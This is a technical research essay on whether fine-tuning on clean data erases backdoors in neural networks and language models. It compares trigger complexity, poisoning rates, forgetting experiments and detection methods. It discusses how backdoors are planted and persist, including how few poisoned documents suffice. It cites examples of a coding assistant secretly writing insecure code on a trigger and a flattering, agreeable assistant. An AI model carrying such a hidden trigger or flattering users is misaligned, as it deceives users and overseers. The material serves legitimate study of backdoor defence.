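In theory, later training on clean data should be more likely to remove a general disposition than a hidden trigger. In a linear model, a disposition to give a constant answer comes from the bias term, which acts like a pixel that is lit in every image. Every error on the clean data changes that term, so the constant answer survives only if the data agrees with it or the errors cancel out.

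The kernel model extends the argument beyond linear classifiers. Each new example j moves the output on an old input i in proportion to Kᵢⱼ, the overlap between the gradients of the two outputs. If every overlap is zero, the old behaviour does not change. If the new inputs are the old ones with contrary targets, the old behaviour decays exponentially, as described above. Most fine-tuning lies in between. A positive overlap moves the old output in the same direction as the new one and a negative overlap moves it in the opposite direction, which is what gradient compatibility describes. Unrelated training can therefore strengthen a behaviour as well as weaken it.

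*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) shows that, with a constant kernel, the change in the old outputs is a fixed linear function of the total change in the weights. How far the weights move therefore matters less than whether they move in directions the old task uses. In the same setting, *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* derives a formula that predicts how the old outputs will change before any training on the new data has taken place. The formula is exact when training adjusts only a final linear layer and a local approximation when it adjusts the whole network.

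The theory gives three rankings, depending on what the later data contains. Under random movement of any size beyond the very small, simple patterns should last longest. Under opposing training, quickly learned patterns, which tend to be the simple ones, should fade first. Under unrelated training, the behaviours that overlap least with the new data should last longest, whatever their complexity. A single round of fine-tuning on medical questions could oppose the flattering assistant's habit and barely affect the coding assistant's backdoor, while the noise in training disturbs both.

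### Where the linear argument fails

The protection in the linear case is exact because the features never change. A deep network learns its features, and the layers that detect a trigger also process ordinary inputs, so fine-tuning can alter those layers even if its data doesn't contain the trigger. Salman and colleagues found that a bias planted in image classifiers persisted less when they fine-tuned every layer than when they fine-tuned only the last.

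We can state more exactly what would have to hold. The trigger's own contribution to the output is f(x ⊕ δ) − f(x), the output with the trigger minus the output without it. Clean training leaves this difference alone only if the gradients on the new data are at right angles to

∇f(x ⊕ δ) − ∇f(x)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. In the linear classifier this expression is just the trigger pattern itself. In a deep network it may involve weights in every layer and it changes as training proceeds, so there is no general reason for it to be at right angles to anything in particular.

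*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) examines whether ordinary networks have this kind of isolation. An update on one input leaves every other output unchanged only if the gradient on that input has zero overlap with the gradients on all the others. Earlier work had found that nonlinear networks are somewhat local, meaning that an update affects similar inputs more than dissimilar ones. In the paper's experiments, ordinary networks were not local enough to prevent forgetting.

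Outputs far from the training data can also change in a systematic direction. In Zhang and colleagues' small artificial task, the function flattened out away from the training data after the network memorised a mislabelled point, although no data there required a change. If fine-tuning has the same effect, it could smooth away a complex behaviour that the new data doesn't cover, as the simplicity argument predicts. But the network that Xu and colleagues started from large random weights kept many of its fluctuations between the training points. Neither experiment tested a behaviour that a network had learned and that later training left out, so it is hard to say which result better predicts what would happen to one.

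### Does clean training eventually erase a backdoor?

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues reached a conclusion that looks incompatible with the linear argument. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2023), they proved that under certain conditions enough clean training always removes a backdoor. The attacker in their analysis trains on a mixture in which a fraction α of the data is poisoned, meaning that it carries the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. The loss is

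L_mix = αL_p + (1 − α)L₀

where L_p is the loss on the poisoned data and L₀ the loss on clean data. The developer then fine-tunes the model on clean data from the original distribution.

The crucial condition is that both losses are strongly convex. A strongly convex loss curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount σ, so it has a single lowest point. Gradient descent with suitable steps approaches that point from any starting weights, so enough training removes the backdoor, whatever its form.

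Li and colleagues also bounded how far the poisoned model starts from the clean optimum:

‖θ_mix − θ₀*‖ ≤ α‖∇L_p(θ₀*)‖ / (ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b)

Here θ_mix minimises the mixed loss, θ₀* minimises the clean loss, and σ_p and σ_b are the minimum curvatures of the poisoned and clean losses. The bound grows with α, and so does their estimate of the number of clean training steps needed. If the two curvatures are equal, the bound and the estimate are both proportional to α, so a dataset with 10% poison would need ten times as many steps as one with 1%. They also concluded that starting with a large learning rate and shrinking it later speeds up the removal.

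This result differs from Salman and colleagues' because of the curvature of the clean loss. In the three-pixel example, the clean loss does not depend on the third weight, so it is flat in that direction. It is therefore not strongly convex, and nothing pulls the weight back towards zero. Both results are correct under their own assumptions. In a real network, whether later clean training removes the backdoor depends on whether the clean loss curves in the directions that hold it.

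Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, adds curvature in every direction, so no direction is perfectly protected. But it can act very slowly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with a default learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0005. In a linear model, these values multiply a weight that the fine-tuning data doesn't affect by 0.999995 at each step. Halving that weight takes about 139,000 steps, or about 14,000 with the momentum setting they used. Their 15 updates on CIFAR-10 came to roughly 3,700 steps, if each update used the whole 25,000-image half of the training set in batches of 512. Even with momentum, that would shrink the weight by only about a sixth. The backdoors in their deep networks did weaken over these updates, probably mainly because training changed features that the backdoors shared with ordinary inputs.

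The theory predicts that more poison makes a backdoor last longer, but this was only partly true in those networks. Li and colleagues counted how many of 14 clean updates a backdoor survived with an attack success rate above 50%. Survival rose with the fraction of poisoned data up to a point, then fell, eventually to zero. They suggest that this happens because deep networks have more complicated losses.

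The prediction about learning rates did better. Raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the backdoor's survival to zero updates, but it also cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 60%. Raising the rate to 0.5 and then lowering it within each update removed the backdoor in a single update in most cases, and accuracy stayed at 91%. This fits the convex analysis, but random movement could also explain it. Under Luo and colleagues' scaling, a learning rate 50 times higher makes directed change 50 times faster and noise-driven change 2,500 times faster. Li and colleagues did not test which kind of change removed the backdoors.

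## Whether a conditional behaviour is complex

The fourth premise of the simplicity argument is that dispositions are simple patterns and conditional behaviours are complex ones. Several standard measures of complexity give sharply different results for functions that almost always return one answer but return another when a rare trigger appears. The premise still sounds plausible, because a rule with an exception takes longer to state than the rule alone.

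### Four functions of 20 bits

Suppose that every input is a string of 20 bits, so that there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and that a model chooses between two responses. We can compare four functions:

- The constant response is the same for every input.
- The one-bit rule gives one response if the first bit is on and the other if it is off.
- The ten-bit trigger gives the normal response unless ten particular bits are all on.
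- Parity gives one response if the number of ones is even and the other if it is odd.

The constant response is the simplest possible behaviour. The ten-bit trigger resembles a backdoor and fires on 1 input in 1,024 (2¹⁰).

**Description length** is how much we must write down to specify a function. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) measures it by counting the connectives (such as AND and OR) in the shortest logical formula for the function. The constant response and the one-bit rule need none, the ten-bit trigger needs nine ANDs, and parity needs 19 exclusive-ors. The count depends on which connectives we allow. If we allow only AND, OR and NOT, parity needs at least 399, which follows from a theorem of Khrapchenko's.

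**Fourier degree** is the counterpart of frequency for functions of bits. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of a set of bits S is their product. As Hahn and Rofin note, every function of bits is a weighted sum of such products:

f(x) = Σ_S c_S Π_{i∈S} xᵢ

The degree is the size of the largest set whose weight c_S is not zero. It tracks how many bits the function combines at once. It is 0 for the constant response, 1 for the one-bit rule and 20 for parity. For the ten-bit trigger, if the output is +1 normally and −1 when the trigger fires,

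f(x) = 1 − 2 Π_{i=1}^{10} (1 + xᵢ)/2

Multiplying this out gives a constant term of 511/512 and 1,023 products, each with weight −1/512. The largest product combines all ten bits, so the degree is 10.

**Average sensitivity** measures how often a small edit to the input changes the output. When all ten trigger bits are on, turning off any one of them changes the response. When exactly nine are on, only turning on the last one does. The average is (1 × 10 + 10 × 1)/1,024, or about 0.02, compared with 1 for the one-bit rule and 20 for parity.

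Degree and average sensitivity give different results for the trigger because degree does not depend on the size of the nonzero weights. For outputs of +1 and −1, the squares of the weights add up to 1, and average sensitivity is the sum of |S|c_S², where c_S is the weight on the product of the bits in set S and |S| is the number of bits in that set. The constant term, for which |S| = 0, accounts for 99.6% of the trigger's total squared weight. The ten-bit product accounts for only about four millionths of it, but any nonzero weight on that product makes the degree 10.

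The time a network takes to learn a function depends on whether it can pick up the relevant bits gradually. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) introduces a measure of this called leap complexity. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product in the function's expansion adds to those before it, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The ten-bit trigger's expansion includes single bits, pairs, triples and so on, so a network can learn one bit at a time and the leap is 1. A parity of k bits has only one product, so its leap is k.

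*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) describes a conjecture that a two-layer network seeing each example once needs about d^max(k−1, 1) examples to learn a function of leap k on d bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 20, a parity of ten bits would need on the order of 20⁹, or 500 billion, examples and the ten-bit trigger on the order of 20, although both have degree 10. These numbers leave out constant factors, which could be large for the trigger because only one in 1,024 random inputs contains it on average. The formula also doesn't cover parity over all the bits, which some networks can learn from suitable starting weights.

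The **volume of weight space** that a function occupies measures how much the weights can vary without changing the function. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the chance that random starting weights land in the region around a trained network where its behaviour hardly changes. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a chance of about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. The negative logarithm of this chance gives a description length for the network of about 1.2 billion bits. Networks that had overfitted their training data occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well.

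The volume for each of the four functions is hard to calculate, but we have some evidence about it. Mingard and colleagues studied a single unit with n input bits and random weights. They proved that the number of inputs for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Few functions output 1 for almost no inputs, while a great many output 1 for about half of them, so each nearly constant function gets a larger share of the weight space on average. Adding layers strengthens this bias. The ten-bit trigger is nearly constant, whereas the one-bit rule and parity each output 1 for half of all inputs.

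The other clue is a theorem by Kövér and colleagues, under which the one-bit rule and parity have zero volume on long enough inputs because every input has a bit whose flip changes the answer. With the ten-bit trigger, no single flip changes the response if at most eight of the ten bits are on, which is true of 1,013 in 1,024 inputs, whatever their length. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a positive volume for the trigger, though it doesn't prove one.

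| Measure | Constant response | One-bit rule | Ten-bit trigger | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives in the shortest formula | 0 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| Fourier degree | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Average sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Leap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Inputs that no single flip affects | 100% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% |

In every row, parity is the most complex function or tied for most complex, and the constant response is the simplest or tied for simplest. The trigger is more complex than the one-bit rule by formula length and degree, but simpler by average sensitivity, which is about 50 times lower.

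The trigger could still be fragile despite its low average sensitivity. If a change in the weights removed it completely, the output would change on only 1 in 1,024 inputs. The new function would be almost identical to the old one by any measure that averages over all inputs, yet the attack success rate would have fallen from 100% to zero. On triggered inputs, ten of the 20 possible flips change the response, compared with one for the one-bit rule and all 20 for parity, which is the same ranking as degree gives. For predicting attack success rates, sensitivity on triggered inputs looks more relevant than the usual average, which Hahn and Rofin's theorem about brittle weights uses.

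### How quickly networks learn fixed triggers

In experiments, networks usually learn fixed triggers quickly, which is consistent with the leap. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs using nine attacks and trained an image classifier on each version of the data. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. The network learned more effective attacks faster. They also tested six attacks at lower poisoning rates, and four of these reached a success rate near 100% with only 0.5% of the images poisoned.

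They used this speed to build a defence. Early in training, they picked out the 1% of examples that the network had learned best, and later trained it to get those examples wrong. This cut attack success rates to nearly chance level. The method would not have worked if the network had learned the backdoor at the same pace as everything else.

Li, Koren and colleagues argue that an attack has to be easy to learn, since otherwise it would fail or need far more poisoned data. But researchers keep the triggers that work, so the attacks in the literature are a biased sample. They show that conditional behaviours can be easy to learn, but not that they usually are. The comparison is also with the whole task of sorting photographs into ten classes, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor is easier to learn than a general disposition. Giving the same answer to every input may well be easier, since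 Rubruck and colleagues found that networks learn to do this first.

The same pattern appears in language models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, trained BERT, an early language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They planted a backdoor triggered by rare strings such as "cf" and "mn", or by the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". They measured the frequencies in the model's input-output function separately for clean and triggered reviews. On triggered reviews, low frequencies made up nearly all of the output, and the high-frequency share was typically a hundredth of the share on clean reviews. The model also converged sooner on the triggered reviews, as the frequency principle predicts.

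This is only limited evidence that a backdoor is a simple function, because the result depends on how the researchers divided the data. Every triggered review had the same target label, so on those reviews alone the correct function is a constant, which has no high frequencies. *ProtegoFed* (2026) similarly attributes the low frequencies to the backdoor's mapping many inputs to one output. A backdoor's output changes abruptly when the trigger is added to an ordinary review, and analysing the triggered and ordinary reviews separately leaves out that change. The analysis explains why the model learns the response quickly, but does not show that the whole conditional function is smooth.

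Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, measure something closer to what an attacker cares about. They define the strength of a feature by how much one more training example containing it changes the model's output on other inputs that contain it:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the average output on inputs with the feature when the training set includes exactly k such examples. The estimate for a small red square added to 1% of CIFAR-10 used 100,000 models, each trained on a random half of the data. The method for finding poisoned data assumes the trigger is the strongest feature present. It worked against a range of standard attacks, which suggests the assumption is often right.

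They also argue that a trigger is not fundamentally different from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which made a classifier more likely to label any picture with a hat as a cat. A tennis ball works as a trigger in ImageNet classifiers without any poisoning, because the data already links it to a class. If they are right, a backdoor is one more learned association, and we have no reason to expect it to be more complex than the others.

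### Why rarity costs so little

Theory suggests that a trigger's rarity in the training data slows learning less than one might expect. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, consider data that varies along only some of the available input directions. A trigger that uses an unused direction doesn't interfere with the original task, so a linear classifier can fit both. An attacker needs enough poisoned examples in total, but these can be a vanishing share of the data. With enough unused directions, a random direction will usually work as a trigger.

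Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how conspicuous the trigger has to be. They analyse a single unit

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

where w, β and c are trained and u is the direction of a feature that the unit can detect. The attacker adds a trigger of size α to a fraction π of one class and changes the labels. Without the squared term, the success of the attack depends on πα². An attacker who uses 100 times fewer poisoned examples must make the trigger ten times larger.

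A feature direction that adapts to the data can align with the trigger. The squared term then responds to α², and its coefficient β also grows with πα² while β is small, so the attack's success depends on πα⁴. The same 100-fold cut in poisoned examples then requires a trigger only about 3.2 times larger. Small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images also needed smaller triggers when they could learn new features. The fixed-kernel model cannot learn new features, so it probably overestimates how hard rare triggers are to learn. This may help explain why Souly and colleagues (2025), cited by Seddik and Seddik, found that poisoning takes a nearly constant number of documents across language models of very different sizes.

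### What the network learns instead of the exact trigger

The ten-bit trigger fires only on an exact match, but trained networks often learn a looser rule. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), backdoored language models still gave harmful responses after researchers moved the trigger to other positions in the prompt and replaced it with different words. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports that in adapters for image generators, most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens that the model represents similarly to the trigger, could also set off the backdoor.

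We can imitate this by letting the ten-bit trigger fire whenever at least eight of its bits are on. It then fires on 56 of the 1,024 inputs instead of one. Its average sensitivity rises from 0.02 to 0.70 because many more inputs lie near the boundary between the two responses. But when all ten bits are on, flipping any one bit no longer turns the trigger off. The looser rule is more complex on average but more stable when the backdoor's full trigger is present, which is another reason not to rely on average sensitivity to predict persistence.

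Evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Mellivora Capensis* that a backdoored classifier's answers withstood perturbations better on triggered images than on clean ones. They also cite work by Chen and colleagues, who found triggered images more sensitive to transformations than clean ones. The results may be compatible, since transforming an image can damage the trigger.

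Triggers can also be easy to detect in a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that ranks every token as a possible trigger using only a fine-tuned language model's weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. If recognising the trigger depended on a delicate arrangement of weights spread across the network, such a simple statistic would probably not have found it.

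### Rare conditions, obscure conditions and elaborate responses

A conditional behaviour can be called complex because its condition rarely holds, because the condition is hard to recognise, or because the response is elaborate. These properties can vary independently, but the simplicity argument does not distinguish between them.

A fixed string is rare but easy to recognise, while parity calls for the unusual response on half of all inputs but depends on every bit. A trigger that fires on 1,024 inputs picked at random from the 1,048,576 is exactly as rare as the ten-bit trigger, but no short rule describes a typical set of this kind, and specifying one takes about 11,700 bits. The trigger's average sensitivity is still only about 0.04. Average sensitivity therefore barely distinguishes a trigger that nine ANDs can describe from one that a network would have to memorise case by case.

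Real triggers differ in the same way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studies a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. The model has to judge both subject and tone. Asking why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire" would not set off the backdoor, because the question is about Harry Potter but isn't obsessive. The condition is also rare. Of 512 texts the researchers sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

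Attackers can also use a grammatical structure or writing style as a trigger. Wu and colleagues call these complex triggers, but the frequency results above came from fixed words and a fixed sentence. In the image experiments, networks were somewhat slower to learn two attacks that work through their internal features instead of a visible pattern. If complexity makes behaviours fade, a backdoor triggered by tone or style should fade sooner than one triggered by a string, even when both triggers are equally rare and produce the same response.

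The response can vary while the condition stays the same. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words. Two make the model repeat a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and two make it write in all capitals or all lower case. The other four make it describe something positive or negative, or continue in French or German. Fluent French is a far more elaborate response than a repeated sentence, but a model that already knows French only has to switch languages.

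In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which particular trigger words change the output language. They identified the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model and language. This overlap is partial, but it suggests that the backdoor mostly redirects an existing ability.

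*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the same family of models and finds that it is easier to detect German triggers inside the model than to control German output. The researchers think this is because the models were pretrained on much less German than French. Recognising the condition and producing the response are therefore at least partly separate, and how hard the response is to produce depends on what the model has already learned.

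When a fixed string switches on an ability the model already has, the only remaining reason to call the behaviour complex is that it is rare. The coding assistant with the hidden string is an example if it learned to write insecure code in pretraining, which seems likely for a model trained on a lot of public code.

### Dispositions that depend on the user

Broad dispositions are not always simple. Flattery and agreement, for example, are different functions, although OpenAI named them together when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. An assistant can flatter everyone with nearly the same response, but to agree with everyone it has to work out what each user thinks and change its answer to match.

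If the user states a view outright, agreeing is like the one-bit rule, with an average sensitivity of 1. Suppose instead that 19 of the 20 bits are hints about the user's view, and the assistant sides with whichever view most of them support. The average sensitivity is then

19 × C(18, 9)/2¹⁸ ≈ 3.5

because a hint matters only when the other 18 are evenly split, which happens in C(18, 9) of their 2¹⁸ combinations. This is about 180 times the average sensitivity of the ten-bit trigger. The degree is 19 instead of 10, and the shortest formula is longer because it has to mention all 19 bits. The assistant nevertheless behaves this way in every conversation, so it has a disposition in the ordinary sense. In this example the broad behaviour is more complex than the hidden one by most of the measures in the table.

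However, a language model may not need to work from the raw hints. Knowing what a writer believes helps to predict the writer's next words, so pretraining could well produce an internal feature that represents the user's opinion. Agreeing would then be a one-bit rule applied to that feature. The same is true of a backdoor if the model already has a feature that detects the trigger phrase. Both behaviours could be equally simple when measured on the model's features instead of the input tokens, and the fourth premise would then give no reason to expect one to outlast the other. They would still differ in how often later training exercises them.

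## Which examples networks forget first

If complex patterns are more fragile than simple ones, a network should forget the examples it learned late before those it learned early. Researchers can test this by recording when a network first gets each training example right and when, during later training, it starts getting it wrong. In some experiments the network does forget late-learned examples first, but in others it retains them as well as early-learned ones. The difference seems to depend mostly on what the later training data contains.

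### Forgetting events

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network forgot each training example, meaning that it classified the example correctly on one presentation and wrongly on the next. Each network trained on a single dataset, so the forgetting came from training on other examples of the same task. About 92% of the MNIST digits were "unforgettable", meaning that in all five training runs the network learned them and never forgot them, compared with 31% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. When the researchers gave 20% of the photographs random labels, the networks forgot the mislabelled ones most often, and none of these was unforgettable.

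The networks tended to learn the forgettable images later. The rank correlation between how late an image was first learned and how often it was forgotten was 0.56, which moderately supports the simplicity argument.

In a further experiment, Toneva and colleagues trained a network alternately on 5,000 photographs with no forgetting events and 5,000 with at least one, switching every 20 passes. Training on the forgettable photographs did little harm to the network's performance on the unforgettable ones, but training on the unforgettable ones did a lot of harm to its performance on the others. This suggests a different explanation, which is that an odd picture of a truck still has most of what makes a truck recognisable, so training on odd trucks also maintains performance on ordinary ones, while ordinary trucks lack whatever the network needs to recognise the odd ones.

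### Training on the second half of the data

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, separated learning from forgetting more cleanly. Their method has four steps:

1. Split a dataset at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it classifies every example in A correctly. For each example, record the pass through the data from which the network is always right. This is its learning time.
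3. Continue training the same network on B alone, testing it on A after every pass.
4. For each example in A, record the pass from which the network is always wrong. This is its second-split forgetting time. Some examples never reach this point.

The network classifies every example in A correctly at the start of the second stage, so this is closer to comparing behaviours that start out equally strong, as the simplicity argument requires.

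Maini and colleagues compared three kinds of example that are hard for networks to learn. Mislabelled examples had a randomly chosen wrong label. Rare examples came from small subgroups of the data. Complex examples came from subgroups that need a more complicated rule, or more data, to learn. In an artificial dataset containing all three, the network forgot the mislabelled examples quickly, forgot the rare ones slowly, and did not forget the complex ones.

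To test complexity on real images, researchers merged MNIST with CIFAR-10 and gave 10% of the images in each a wrong label. The CIFAR-10 photographs were the complex examples, since telling a cat from a dog is harder than telling a 3 from a 7. The network learned many of the correctly labelled photographs as slowly as the mislabelled images, so learning time did not distinguish the two groups. In the second stage of training, it forgot the mislabelled images quickly, but forgetting times for correctly labelled photographs and digits were similar. Complexity predicted slow learning but hardly predicted forgetting, which is evidence against the idea that one follows from the other.

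The test of rarity gave a similar result. The researchers built 20 classes, each from five subgroups of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Subgroup size strongly predicted how soon the network learned an image but barely predicted how soon it forgot one. However, even the smallest subgroup would have had about 16 images in each half, so the network still got some practice on it in the second stage. It might forget a unique example sooner.

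Forgetting time also detected wrong labels well. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong, its AUC was 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a 94% chance of ranking as more suspect than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Guessing would score 0.5. Learning time scored 0.74 and the number of forgetting events only 0.58, possibly because a network often learns mislabelled images so late that it has little time left to forget them. The network's average confidence in the given label during the first stage did just as well as forgetting time, at 0.95. The more important result for persistence is that examples that are equally slow to learn can differ greatly in how soon they are forgotten.

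Networks can forget an example early even when its label is correct. Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from aeroplanes. The first images it forgot included aeroplanes against green backgrounds and horses against the sky. The network had apparently been relying on the background, which was misleading in these images.

All of this depends on the learning rate in the second stage. A large network can learn B without forgetting anything in A if the rate is very small, but may forget everything if it is very large.

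### Why regular patterns survive

Maini and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear classifier. Suppose that each example is a group direction plus random noise, x = μ + z, and that the directions of different groups are at right angles. An old example with label y (+1 or −1) is correctly classified while its margin, y(w·x), is positive. Training on B adds a positive multiple cⱼ of yⱼxⱼ to the weights w for each new example j, so the old margin changes by

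Δ = Σⱼ cⱼ y yⱼ (x·xⱼ)

The product x·xⱼ is large when the new example belongs to the same group as the old one, and close to zero otherwise. This product is the overlap from the kernel account of unlearning, applied to single examples.

For a correctly labelled complex example, B contains others from the same group with the same label. Their terms are positive, so training on B keeps strengthening the old answer. If the example is mislabelled, the others from its group in B have the opposite label. Their terms are negative, and a hundred of them weaken the old answer a hundred times as much as one does. A rare example has no others from its group in B, so only noise terms remain. These mostly cancel because their signs are random, and a hundred of them typically add up to only about ten times the size of one.

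If training on B continues forever, the weights settle at a solution that depends only on B, and noise leaves the classifier about as accurate as a coin toss on rare examples. Maini and colleagues prove this for the case where A has one example of each hard kind and B has no rare or mislabelled examples.

In this proof, "complex" means only that the group's direction is weaker than usual relative to the noise. The proof doesn't cover functions like parity. Support from the new data protects a complex example from being forgotten here, and a simple pattern without that support would be no safer than a rare example.

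A backdoored input doesn't exactly fit any of the three kinds. Apart from the trigger, it looks like a mislabelled example, because clean data contains similar inputs with the correct response. The trigger is like a rare example, because nothing in the clean data resembles it.

### When the later task is different

An experiment in which the later data had different classes gave the opposite result. In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, into two tasks of 50. They trained ten networks for 100 passes on the first task and then 100 on the second. The networks mostly remembered the images they had learned early, and often forgot the ones they had learned late as soon as the second task began. This is the result expected from the simplicity argument, and the researchers call it a reverse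 simplicity bias.

The reported correlation between how quickly the networks learned an image and the share of networks that remembered it is 0.995. This probably overstates how well learning speed predicts whether a network will remember a single image. The calculation used averages over groups of images, which removes most of the scatter. It also counted an image as remembered only if the network classified it correctly at the end of both tasks, so an image that a network never learned counts as evidence that slowly learned images are forgotten, even though there was nothing to forget. The direction of the effect seems reliable, however, because it also appeared with other datasets and network designs.

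The two results are compatible if forgetting depends on what the later data still reinforces. Maini and colleagues' second stage still required the network to tell cats from dogs, so training kept reinforcing the difficult distinctions. Hacohen and Tuytelaars' second task left out the original classes, so the network no longer needed the fine distinctions between them, though broad features such as colour and outline were presumably still useful. A network may also end the first task more confident about the images it learned early, in which case the same disturbance would change its answers on the late ones first. The experiment did not equalise confidence, so it doesn't show that complex patterns are more fragile than simple ones when both start out equally strong.

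Hacohen and Tuytelaars also tried mixing old images into the second task, a method called replay. They saved 4%, 12% or 40% as many images as the task contained. The networks still forgot the late-learned images first, but with more replay they remembered images learned progressively later. For language models, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, even at high learning rates that would otherwise cause a lot of it.

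### A rule and its exceptions

A conditional behaviour is often an exception to a general rule. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when a learner meets the exceptions first. In the study, 207 people sorted cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs varied in wing shape, body pattern and antenna type, giving eight different bugs. A rule based on one feature classified six of them correctly. The other two were exceptions, whose labels were the opposite of what the rule predicted.

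Each person saw 240 bugs in five blocks of 48, with feedback after every answer, and then took a test without feedback. The researchers used three orders:

- In the mixed order, a quarter of the bugs in every block were exceptions.
- In the simple-to-complex order, the share of exceptions rose from zero in the first block to half in the last.
- In the complex-to-simple order, the share fell from half to zero.

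Each bug appeared equally often overall in all three orders. The researchers also trained 207 small networks, one on each participant's exact sequence, and used the test answers to infer which strategy each person or network was following.

| Order | People using the rule and exceptions | Networks using the rule and exceptions | People using the rule alone | Networks using the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
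| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Mixed | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

When the exceptions came early and then disappeared, most people and most networks ended up following only the rule. Some had never learned the exceptions, while others had learned them and then lost them. In the complex-to-simple group, only 65.5% of the people who followed the full strategy in one block still followed it in the next, compared with 94.8% in the simple-to-complex group.

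This is weaker evidence than it looks that a simple rule outlasts its exceptions, because the later training kept rewarding the rule and did nothing to support the exceptions. It also worked against them, since each exception matches three bugs with the opposite label on the feature that defines the rule. In Maini and colleagues' terms, the exceptions were like mislabelled examples, although their labels were correct.

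The networks' forgetting was also easy to reverse. Rubruck and colleagues retrained every network on one more block of 48 bugs in the mixed proportions, including 12 exceptions. After that block, the complex-to-simple networks did as well on the exceptions as the mixed-order ones, so the earlier gap reflected what the networks had seen most recently. The mixed-order networks had typically needed 144 bugs, about 36 of them exceptions, to pass 60% accuracy on the exceptions. The quick recovery suggests that what the complex-to-simple networks had learned about the exceptions was suppressed rather than erased, although a proper test would compare them with networks that had learned only the rule. The people did not get an extra block, so we don't know whether they would have recovered as quickly.

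### Facts and skills in language models

Language models can even forget rules in the order they learned them. Luo and colleagues found this when they pretrained a model on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned it with some of the rules deleted. In one version, each symbol had six possible expansions during pretraining, and fine-tuning kept three of them. The time to learn a rule at level ℓ grew roughly as 6^(ℓ+1), and the time to stop using it grew as 3^(ℓ/2). From the lowest to the highest of the four levels, learning time therefore increased 216-fold and forgetting time about fivefold. The researchers think forgetting times vary much less because fine-tuning reuses the representations built in pretraining instead of constructing them level by level.

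The broadest measurements for full-sized models come from Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They examined nearly 30 combinations of model and later training on 12 public benchmarks, and counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly after it. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so some apparent forgetting is just a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one. With k options, and accuracy a before and a′ after, they estimate the share of such cases as

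(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′)

If a model scored 60% on four-option questions both times, chance alone would make it seem to have forgotten 5.3% of them, so the researchers subtract this amount.

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models usually forgot less. When developers trained base models to follow instructions or to reason, the losses were mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, while maths and logic improved. Liu and colleagues found that models learn multi-step arithmetic late in pretraining, so if the simplicity argument were right, maths should have been among the first things forgotten. A more likely explanation is that this kind of training includes plenty of maths and little about culture.

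Some measured losses were failures to answer in the required format. Models trained on programming problems sometimes put the answer to a general question inside Python code, so the training may well have left the fact intact.

Individual facts resemble Maini and colleagues' rare examples, because practising one fact, such as a state's capital, seldom helps a model remember another. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tests models on such isolated facts. After fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, the models make false statements, which the paper treats as a sign that they have forgotten some of the facts they already knew.

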